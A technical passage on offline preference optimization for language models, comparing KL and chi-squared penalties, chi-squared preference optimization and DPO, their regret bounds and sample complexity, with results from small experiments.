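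Simulations with linear rewards agree with the theory. Regret in the KL objective varied with how well the reference policy covered the optimal one, whereas regret in the chi-squared objective was almost the same for every reference policy once the sample was large enough.

### When KL is enough

The importance of the choice of penalty depends on the errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare), loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. When they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high fitted reward but are no better than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails.

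This is somewhat reassuring about KL, but it doesn't contradict the four-response example. Utility can grow arbitrarily high only if it has no upper limit, and the example keeps all rewards between 0 and 1. Its errors are bounded and so have very light tails, but DPO still overoptimizes because, when $\beta$ is small, the apparent gain from a rare error of size 1 outweighs the KL penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They tuned the strength of each penalty separately and used five random seeds.

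| Policy | Median true reward (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 (0.80) |
| KL penalty | 16.81 (0.27) |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 (0.07) |

Each penalty prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The chi-squared results were more consistent across seeds. The experiment used reinforcement learning with fresh samples, so it provides little evidence about how the two penalties compare in an offline loss.

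The case for chi-squared weakens further when the data come from another model, because $D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ then measures coverage under the wrong distribution. In the simulation by Barla and colleagues, a policy that always gives the best response has coverage 1.08 under the data distribution but 4,000 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the mixed penalty lets the policy give that response at most 0.3% of the time, even if the fitted reward is exactly right. A KL penalty would allow 85% if the other responses had reward 0. DPO also failed in their test, but for a different reason, so a weaker penalty did not fix the problem there. When both methods learned from data that matched the reference policy, the chi-squared method beat DPO.

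## Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues built the mixed chi-squared penalty into an offline training method called chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), released in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. χPO trains on the same comparisons as DPO, also without a reward model or sampling, and differs from DPO in little more than the function that turns probability ratios into implicit rewards. Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO that does not require a convex policy class, although it needs some other assumptions.

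### Repairing DPO's substitution

DPO works because one can recover the reward from the optimal KL-regularized policy, and other penalties allow something similar. An f-divergence between a policy and the reference is the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for some function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The KL divergence has $f(z)=z\log z$, and the chi-squared divergence has $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2$.

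Suppose the optimal policy gives every response some probability. Moving a little probability from one response to another then cannot help, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for all responses to a prompt. This gives

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x),$$

where the constant $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two responses.

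For pure chi-squared, $f'(z)=z-1$, which is only −1 at $z=0$. The marginal penalty for lowering a bad response's probability therefore stays bounded as that probability approaches zero, and the optimal policy may remove the response entirely. For example, if two responses are equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the formula requires their ratios to differ by 10. But the ratios average 1, so they can differ by at most 2. The optimal policy always gives the better response, as it would for any gap of 0.2 or more. Inferring the gap from this policy's ratios would give 0.2 and a predicted preference of 55% for the better response, when the true figure is 73%.

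A KL term prevents this because its derivative, $\log z+1$, falls to minus infinity at zero. Adding the two derivatives gives the link of the mixed penalty:

$$(z-1)+(\log z+1)=z+\log z=\phi(z).$$

In the example, the optimal ratios are now about 1.9993 and 0.0007. The worse response keeps 0.03% of the probability, and the two link values differ by 10, which recovers the gap of 1.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a smooth $f$ whose derivative has a limit at zero, such a substitution is valid exactly when that limit is minus infinity, even if $f$ is not convex. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which combines comparisons with numerical ratings, also keeps the KL term in its chi-squared variant.

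The weight $\gamma$ on the KL term hardly matters in theory, since Huang and colleagues get the same guarantee with the link $z+\gamma\log z$ for any positive $\gamma$ up to 1. With a small $\gamma$, though, the policy has to encode rewards in extremely small probabilities. At $\gamma=0.01$, the worse response in the example would have a probability of about $10^{-347}$.

### The loss beside DPO's

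Write $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the preferred and rejected responses. The losses on one comparison are

$$\text{DPO:}\quad-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log z^+-\beta\log z^-\big),$$

$$\text{χPO:}\quad-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta(z^++\log z^+)-\beta(z^-+\log z^-)\big]\Big).$$

The clipping operation limits values to $[-2R, 2R]$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The target policy's implicit rewards never differ by more than $2R$, so clipping does not affect how well it fits. With $R=1$, a pair stops influencing gradient descent once the predicted preference passes 88%. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by more than 2 units also has no influence, so gradient descent gets no signal from that pair to correct the mistake.

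χPO's link function mainly reduces how far probabilities have to rise to fit a preference. With $\beta=0.1$, fitting a 73% preference by raising only the preferred response's probability takes a factor of 22,000 under DPO but only 8.8 under χPO. If only the rejected response's probability changes, it must fall by a factor of about 8,100 under χPO, compared with 22,000 under DPO.

Raising a response's log-probability by a small amount changes its implicit reward by $\beta(1+z)$ times that amount, compared with $\beta$ under DPO, where $z$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. At the start of training every ratio is 1, so χPO behaves like DPO with twice the $\beta$, but it departs from DPO when ratios grow large. When both responses in a pair have lost most of their probability, the ratio terms are close to zero and the two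 losses are nearly equal for the same $\beta$.

### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a policy class that contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that, for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $V$, where $V\ge R$. Define

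$$\epsilon_n=V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparator at once and up to a numerical constant,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\epsilon_n\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\;+\;\beta\,C^{\pi^*}\;+\;\frac{\epsilon_n^2}{\beta}.$$

The first term is statistical error, which comes from judging the comparator with finitely many labels. The second is bias, the reward the learner gives up because of the penalty even when the fitted reward is right. The third is overoptimization error, which falls as $1/(\beta n)$. The bound depends on data coverage only for the comparator.

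Suppose $\epsilon_n=0.01$ and the comparator has coverage 4:

| $\beta$ | Statistical error | Bias | Overoptimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.222 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.222 |

In general, $\beta=\epsilon_n/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes all three terms equal. For fixed $R$ and $V$, the regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

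The probability ratios of whole responses are often very large, but some useful comparators still have small coverage. One is the policy that draws 16 responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and returns the one with the highest true reward. It returns any given response at most 16 times as often as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, because the response has only 16 chances to appear. When individual responses are rare, its $L_1$ coverage is about 8, regardless of their length. Nobody can run this policy, since it needs the true reward, but it can still serve as a comparator. With $\epsilon_n=0.01$ and a suitable $\beta$, χPO comes within about 0.09 of this policy's expected reward, ignoring the hidden constant.

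The guarantee is still not useful against comparators that differ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a small factor at every token, because their coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length. Some other pessimistic methods have guarantees that depend on smaller coefficients, which reflect the structure of the reward class. Huang and colleagues say that their techniques do not appear to give such guarantees.

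### How the penalty cancels the error

The proof starts from the in-distribution error bound. χPO is maximum likelihood over the rewards that the policy class can express, so the implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is accurate on average over pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the reward differences under $\hat r$ on these pairs.

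The learned policy is optimal for the penalized objective under its own implicit reward. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes the expected implicit reward and the penalty by the same amount, which is proportional to the difference between the two responses' values of $\beta\phi$, because $\phi$ is the derivative of the penalty function. Small moves therefore don't improve the objective, and since the penalty is convex, neither do large ones. This is true of any policy in the class, however badly it fits the labels. Training matters because it makes the implicit reward accurate on the data.

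Write $D(\pi)$ for the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as the comparator under $\hat r$ with the penalty,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\beta D(\pi^*)\Big\}+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]-\beta D(\hat\pi)\Big\}.$$

Shifting $\hat r$ by a constant for each prompt leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so one can measure both errors relative to responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The change-of-measure inequality then bounds the first expectation by $\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. The comparator's penalty is at most $\frac32\beta C^{\pi^*}$, which accounts for the bias term.

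The second bracket involves the learned policy, whose coverage could be enormous. Dropping the KL term, which only helps, leaves at most

$$\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^{\hat\pi}-1\big)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

The inequality holds because $\epsilon\sqrt{C}$ is at most $\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta C}{2}$ for every $C$. The learned policy's coverage no longer appears, leaving only the overoptimization term and a small remainder.

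A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way. The policy that produces a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time has coverage 101 and a KL divergence of 0.082. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the fit could overestimate this policy's value by 0.10. At $\beta=0.005$, a KL penalty subtracts 0.0004 from the policy's score, while a chi-squared penalty subtracts 0.25.

This is the usual argument for pessimism, with $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ as the uncertainty about each policy. As a function of coverage, the penalty plus a constant is a straight line that touches this square-root curve at $C^\pi=(\epsilon/\beta)^2$ and lies above it everywhere else. The choice of $\beta$ therefore sets the coverage at which the penalty is tight. At other coverage levels, the penalty overstates the uncertainty, which is safe but gives up reward.

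An earlier penalty for contextual bandits, by Wang and others, averages $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, whereas the chi-squared penalty averages $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the reference policy itself, the earlier penalty's average equals the number of possible responses, which makes it unusable when there are $10^{470}$ of them. The chi-squared penalty remains usable because its average is 1 regardless of the number of responses.

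### Tuning β to an unknown coverage

The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the comparator one hopes to match, which is usually unknown. One can instead set $\beta$ equal to $\epsilon_n$. The regret bound then grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the coverage. For a comparator with coverage 100, the three terms in the bound add up to $111\,\epsilon_n$, compared with $30\,\epsilon_n$ after ideal tuning.

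Huang and colleagues also prove that, when the policy class comes from a class of bounded reward functions, a single value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate against all comparators at once. This $\beta$ is the one tuned to the comparator $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi)$ minus its ideally tuned regret bound. The learned policy's value is then at least this maximum, and so at least the same difference for every other comparator. But finding this $\beta$ requires the true value of every policy, and they say it is unclear how to select it from data.

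Held-out comparisons are a poor way to choose $\beta$, because they may miss the responses on which the candidate policies differ. In practice a developer would train with several values of $\beta$ and have someone judge the outputs. That can work, but a purely offline learner does not have these new judgements.

### Does the bound on implicit rewards assume the answer?

The assumption about $V$ seems to conflict with the theorem's purpose, which is to avoid needing all-policy coverage. The same reasoning that capped the target policy's ratios shows that the assumption limits every ratio in the class to at most $1+V/\beta$. The theorem therefore assumes all-policy coverage of at most $1+V/\beta$.

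Huang and colleagues answer that the target policy already satisfies the bound, because its implicit reward differences equal the true ones. A learner could therefore, in principle, delete every policy whose implicit rewards differ by more than $2R$ without removing the target. DPO has no equivalent option because its target can have ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, so a class that contains the target cannot in general have small all-policy coverage. At $R=1$, $V=2$ and $\beta=0.01$, the limits on the ratios are 201 for χPO and about $10^{43}$ for DPO.

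Theorem 3.1 also gives a faster rate than the all-policy bound alone. Without the cancellation, the error for the learned policy would be about $\epsilon\sqrt{V/\beta}$. Balancing that against the bias gives regret of order $n^{-1/3}$, so reducing the regret tenfold would take 1,000 times as many comparisons, rather than the 100 times as many needed under Theorem 3.1.

The answer is mathematically sound but leaves a practical gap, because gradient descent does not delete policies. Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure and control $V$, for instance by clipping. But the clipping in the loss applies only to compared responses, while the assumption covers every possible response. In the earlier example, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ splits evenly between two responses and almost never gives a third, and annotators prefer the first to the second 75% of the time. Suppose the third response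 has probability $10^{-10}$ and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 63.6% | 36.4% | almost 0 | 75% |
| Half leaks | 33.9% | 16.1% | 50% | 75% |

On any dataset without the third response, both policies have the same χPO loss, and clipping changes neither loss. The bound on implicit rewards rules out the second policy, because that policy gives the third response an implicit reward of about 5 billion. With $V=2$, no policy in the class can give that response a probability above $3\times10^{-10}$.

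Pipano and colleagues generalize this point by proving that, for every valid choice of $f$, the loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset. The loss alone therefore cannot keep a policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on responses outside the dataset. χPO's theorem relies on a restriction on the policy class to do this, and nobody has shown that a trained network satisfies that restriction for a useful value of $V$.

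A two-stage variant avoids the assumption. Huang and colleagues call it χ²-RLHF. It fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The small number $\eta$ keeps each penalty below $\beta/\eta$, so one extreme ratio cannot dominate the average. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\beta=1$, the leaking policy would still incur a penalty of about 500. This variant needs extra prompts and, in practice, samples from the policy, but no new labels.

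### A target that moves with β

Realizability is also a stronger condition than it appears, because the policy class must contain the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and this policy changes with $\beta$. The recommended $\beta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the class must contain a different optimal policy for each sample size $n$.

For a model that writes one token at a time, this target may be harder to represent than DPO's. Under a KL penalty, the optimal next-token probabilities depend only on the rewards of responses that continue the current text, because the normalizing constant cancels. Under the mixed penalty, the constant is inside the inverse link and doesn't cancel. Suppose two continuations are equally likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, have rewards 1 unit apart, and $\beta=0.1$. Under KL, the optimal odds between them are always about 22,000 to 1. Under the mixed penalty,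 the odds can be that high when better responses exist elsewhere, or as low as 2.2 to 1 when these two are far better than everything else. To choose the next token correctly, the network must in effect encode the rewards of responses that don't continue the current text. It is not known whether this is a real obstacle for large networks.

The requirement that the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is easier to check and often fails. In Barla and colleagues' simulation, violating it alone made χPO miss the best response.

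### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. They trained Pythia-1b on the TL;DR summaries and used GPT-4o to judge the results against a baseline. The figures are win rates over three seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
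| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

The first row is a standard DPO setting, and the methods are indistinguishable there. It is also the best result for each method, so the table gives no evidence that χPO reaches a higher peak. It does show that χPO tolerates long training and a small $\beta$ far better than DPO, which matters when the right $\beta$ and stopping point are not known in advance.

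DPO's collapse at $\beta=0.005$ is unsurprising, because to predict a 73% preference at that setting, it must change the odds between two responses by a factor of about $10^{87}$. χPO can predict the same preference by making the preferred response 196 times as likely.

Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ favours χPO, because its penalty is the KL penalty plus another term. Near the reference policy, χPO matches DPO with twice the $\beta$, so a fairer comparison in the first three rows would have included DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Huang and colleagues also report that χPO stayed closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in KL divergence at the same $\beta$. A stronger penalty would be expected to have this effect, so the result alone does not show that the chi-squared form is better.

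The experiment doesn't test the theorem closely either. The TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023, so the reference policy cannot have written the compared summaries. After four passes, χPO did better with the weaker penalty, 51.6% against 48.0%. If overoptimization in the theorem's sense caused the decline at $\beta=0.05$, a smaller $\beta$ should have made it worse. The difference is about two standard errors with three seeds, so it may be noise.

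### Later tests and a rival loss

Pipano and colleagues, who developed SquaredPO, repeated the comparison in 2026 on a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, again with TL;DR. They trained a small set of added weights and used $\beta=0.01$ for every method. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of 512 validation posts with the original model's.

| Passes through the data | χPO | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
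| 1 | 51.2% (±0.8) | 51.8% (±1.0) | 50.8% (±0.7) |
| 2 | 48.9% (±1.1) | 45.0% (±1.1) | 50.6% (±1.1) |
| 4 | 48.3% (±1.1) | 34.7% (±1.3) | 51.0% (±0.7) |

The results follow the same pattern as the small model's, with DPO losing 17 points between the first and fourth pass and χPO losing 3. But no method improved the model by more than 2 points, so this experiment tests whether the methods avoid harm rather than whether they learn preferences. After one pass, the methods were also nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2.0, with length-corrected win rates between 29.2% and 29.6%, and on MT-Bench, with scores between 7.90 and 7.93. Barla and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback are better evidence that χPO can improve models of this size. In those experiments, χPO beat DPO+SFT on both models but lost to their ensemble method.

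Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to stop preferred responses from losing probability during training. Their argument uses the version of the problem that penalizes only responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside, probability moves to it without penalty, and each response in the dataset ends up with at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ minimizes $f$.

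| Method | $f(z)$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $z\log z$ | 0.37 |
| χPO | $\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ | 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | $\frac12(\log z)^2$ | 1 |

By this criterion, χPO is less prone to the problem than DPO but not free of it. Pipano and colleagues prove that $c\ge1$ is necessary to avoid the forced decline, but they do not prove that it is sufficient. In their Llama experiment, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a smaller Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. The decline here went along with falling win rates, though Song and colleagues' example with shared features shows that a decline in these probabilities is not always harmful.

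SquaredPO's stability comes with a drawback that is only partly visible in its win rates. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log z/z$, which peaks when a response is 2.7 times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and falls after that. At $\beta=0.01$ the peak is only 0.0037, so making good responses more likely barely increases the implicit reward. The method can predict a 73% preference by cutting the rejected response to 3.4% of its reference probability, a tiny change by DPO's standards. Its win rates stay within about a percentage point of 50%, as one would expect from a policy that barely moved. The function $f$ is also convex only up to a ratio of 2.7. The proof that a policy is optimal under its own implicit reward needs convexity, so χPO's regret bound does not carry over to SquaredPO.

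*SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to robustness and to differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also extends χPO, adding a reward estimated from ratings to the one estimated from comparisons before applying the inverse link. Under the mixed penalty, a high rating for a rare response therefore raises its probability roughly in proportion to the rating, not exponentially.

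## How many comparisons are needed

χPO's regret bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Several papers on KL-regularized learning prove that twice as many are enough. Both claims are correct, because the first concerns plain reward and the second concerns the regularized objective $J_\beta$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons that brings the regret down to $\varepsilon$ is roughly

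$$\text{plain reward:}\quad n\approx\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad\text{KL-regularized:}\quad n\approx\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\beta\,\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient. Doubling the coverage coefficient doubles both numbers. Going from a thousand candidate policies to a million also doubles them, since only the logarithm counts. But reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 10.

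The number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ because nearly equal responses are hard to rank. If two responses' rewards differ by 0.1, annotators prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons of that pair for the estimated gap to reach twice its standard error. A gap of 0.01 takes about 160,000. The bound in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, even though the method chooses which trajectories annotators compare.

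### Why regularization speeds up learning

The regularized regret of a policy $\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$, by the same rearrangement that gives the optimal policy. Suppose the fitted reward is off by a small amount $g(y)$ on each response. The learned policy then differs from $\pi^*_\beta$ by a factor of $e^{g/\beta}$, up to normalization. The KL divergence between two such close distributions is about half the variance of $g/\beta$, so

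$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*_\beta}\big[g(y)\big].$$

If a prompt has two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 1, and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. If the fit overstates the gap by 0.2, the learned policy gives that response 76.9% of the time and has a regret of 0.0037. If the overstatement is only 0.1, the regret is 0.00095, about a quarter as much. The regret is roughly proportional to the squared error of the fit, so both fall as $1/n$.

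Regularization helps because it adds curvature. Near its peak, the regularized objective falls with the square of the distance from the best policy, so small mistakes reduce it very little. Expected reward alone is linear in the policy's probabilities. A learner that always gives the response with the higher fitted reward loses the full difference in true reward when it ranks two responses wrongly, which easily happens when that difference is about as large as the error in the fitted rewards. Its worst-case regret is therefore proportional to that error, which falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

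### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

The first analyses of the regularized objective either did not get this gain or needed a stronger coverage condition to get it. Xiong and colleagues' pessimistic method needs coverage of only the optimal policy, but their guarantee has the slow $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the proof, in which the KL terms cancel and leave the average reward error $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]$. They show that the resulting bound cannot fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

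In 2024, Heyang Zhao, Ye and others kept the curvature in their analysis and reached the $1/\varepsilon$ rate. But their bound averages the squared error over a policy between the learned one and the optimal one. This intermediate policy depends on the data, so they had to assume all-policy coverage.

Zhao and colleagues removed that assumption in 2025 by making the fitted reward pessimistic. If the fitted reward never overestimates a response's true reward, moving from the optimal policy towards the learned one lowers the probability of the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is then highest under the optimal policy, so the data only need to cover that policy.

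For example, suppose two responses have equal rewards, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces the second 1% of the time, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself. If the fit overestimates the second response's reward by 0.5, the learned policy produces that response 60% of the time and has a regularized regret of 0.21. If the fit underestimates the reward by 0.5, the learned policy almost never produces that response, and the regret is only 0.001.

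Their upper bound does not use the probability ratio. It uses a coverage coefficient that counts only errors the reward class can make:

$$D^2_{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi^*}\left[\sup_{g,h}\frac{\big(g(x,y)-h(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g-h)^2\big]}\right].$$

The supremum runs over pairs of reward functions in the class.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third is the best, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it once in 1,000 draws. The optimal policy gives it 500 times as often as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, but $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is at most 12, because the rewards of the first two responses add up to the reward of the third.

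That example relies on numerical rewards. Comparing only the first two responses would not determine the third one's advantage, as with response D in the extrapolation example. For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues use a variance-based version of the coefficient, which does not change when the same constant is added to every reward. In this example, it again grows in proportion to how rare the third response is.

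Other work replaces the dependence on coverage with a different factor in the sample size. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that a 2025 method by Wu and others reaches the fast rate from preference data without pessimism, but its sample size contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is also the cap on a KL-optimal policy's probability ratios.

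The table lists the main results for the two objectives and the chi-squared one. Here $\mathcal N$, the covering number of the reward class, plays the role of $|\Pi|$, and $d$ is the number of features. The entries omit constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the reward range.

| Source | Objective | Coverage condition | Samples needed | Bound | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
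| Zhu and colleagues | Plain reward | Feature coverage $\Lambda$ of the optimal policy | $\Lambda^2d/\varepsilon^2$ | Upper and lower | Comparisons, linear reward |
| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | Plain reward | $C^{\pi^*}$ of any comparator | $C^{\pi^*}\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | Upper | Comparisons from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, realizability, bounded implicit rewards |
| Xiong and colleagues | KL-regularized | Optimal policy only | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | Upper | Comparisons, linear reward |
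| Heyang Zhao and others | KL-regularized | All policies, $D^2$ | $D^2\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Upper | Realizable reward class |
| Zhao and colleagues | KL-regularized | Optimal policy only, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ | $D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Upper | Numerical rewards or comparisons, pessimism |
| Zhao and colleagues | KL-regularized | Optimal policy only, $C$ | $C\log\mathcal N\cdot\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ | Lower | Small $\varepsilon$, $C\le e^{1/(4\beta)}$ |
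| Wu and others | KL-regularized | None beyond bounded rewards | $e^{1/\beta}\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Upper | Comparisons, no pessimism |
| Ji, Di and colleagues | KL-regularized | Optimal policy only, $C$ | $SAC\cdot\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ | Upper and lower | Numerical rewards, $S$ prompts, $A$ responses, no shared features |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chi-squared-regularized | None | $\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Upper and lower | Numerical rewards or comparisons |

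The $1/\varepsilon$ rate holds for either direction of the KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove this for the forward KL divergence, which averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's responses, in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Beyond single-step problems, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a proof of the same rate for two-player zero-sum games.

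### The gain disappears as β shrinks

The minimum in the lower bounds limits how much regularization can reduce the number of samples needed. The fast rate needs fewer samples only when the target regret $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, and the reduction is then a factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$. For a regret of 0.01, the reduction is tenfold at $\beta=0.1$, and there is no reduction at $\beta=0.01$.

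Ji, Di and colleagues work out this transition for problems in which every response has its own unknown reward. They prove that a version of Zhao and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm has a regret of at most about

$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC}{\beta n},\;\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\},$$

and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. With one prompt, ten responses, coverage 10 and $\beta=0.1$, the two terms are equal at 10,000 samples.

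| Samples | Slow term | Fast term | Regret, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At $\beta=0.01$ the fast rate would begin only at a million samples.

The factor $A$ in this bound is new. Earlier lower bounds came from comparing problems with a single uncertain response, so they do not show how the difficulty grows with the number of responses. Ji, Di and colleagues use problems with many equally good responses. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is uniform over 300 responses and 100 of them tie for best. Under a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads over all 100, so its coverage is only 3. But each response appears in only one sample in 300 on average, and the learner has to find out which ones are good. So low coverage alone does not make the problem easy when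 responses share no features.

A developer who cares about plain reward cannot keep $\beta$ fixed, because plain regret can exceed regularized regret by up to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose the comparator $\pi^*$ always gives a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces 1% of the time, so its KL divergence is 4.6. To guarantee a plain regret of 0.1, one could allow 0.05 for the regularized regret and 0.05 for the KL term. Then $\beta$ must be at most $0.05/4.6\approx0.011$. This is below the regularized regret target of 0.05, so the slow rate applies.

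The same happens for every comparator with a KL divergence above 1. A comparator closer to the reference allows a larger $\beta$. At a KL divergence of 0.1, $\beta$ can be ten times the target regret $\varepsilon$, which reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of ten. But $\beta$ must still fall in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the number of comparisons again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Near-certain preferences and the reward range

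The sample sizes for preference data also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range $R$. It comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose annotators prefer one response with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. After $m$ comparisons of that pair, the variance of the estimated gap is about

$$\frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}=\frac{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}{m}.$$

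When the preference is nearly certain, almost every label is the same, and the rare exceptions carry most of the information about the size of the gap. The next table shows how many comparisons are needed when the gap equals the full range. The last column gives $e^{4R}$, the factor that χPO's bound implies for the number of comparisons.

| Range $R$ | Preference at the full gap | Variance factor | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | $e^{4R}$ |
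|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 509 | 55 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 | 2,214 | 163,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,042 | 485 million |

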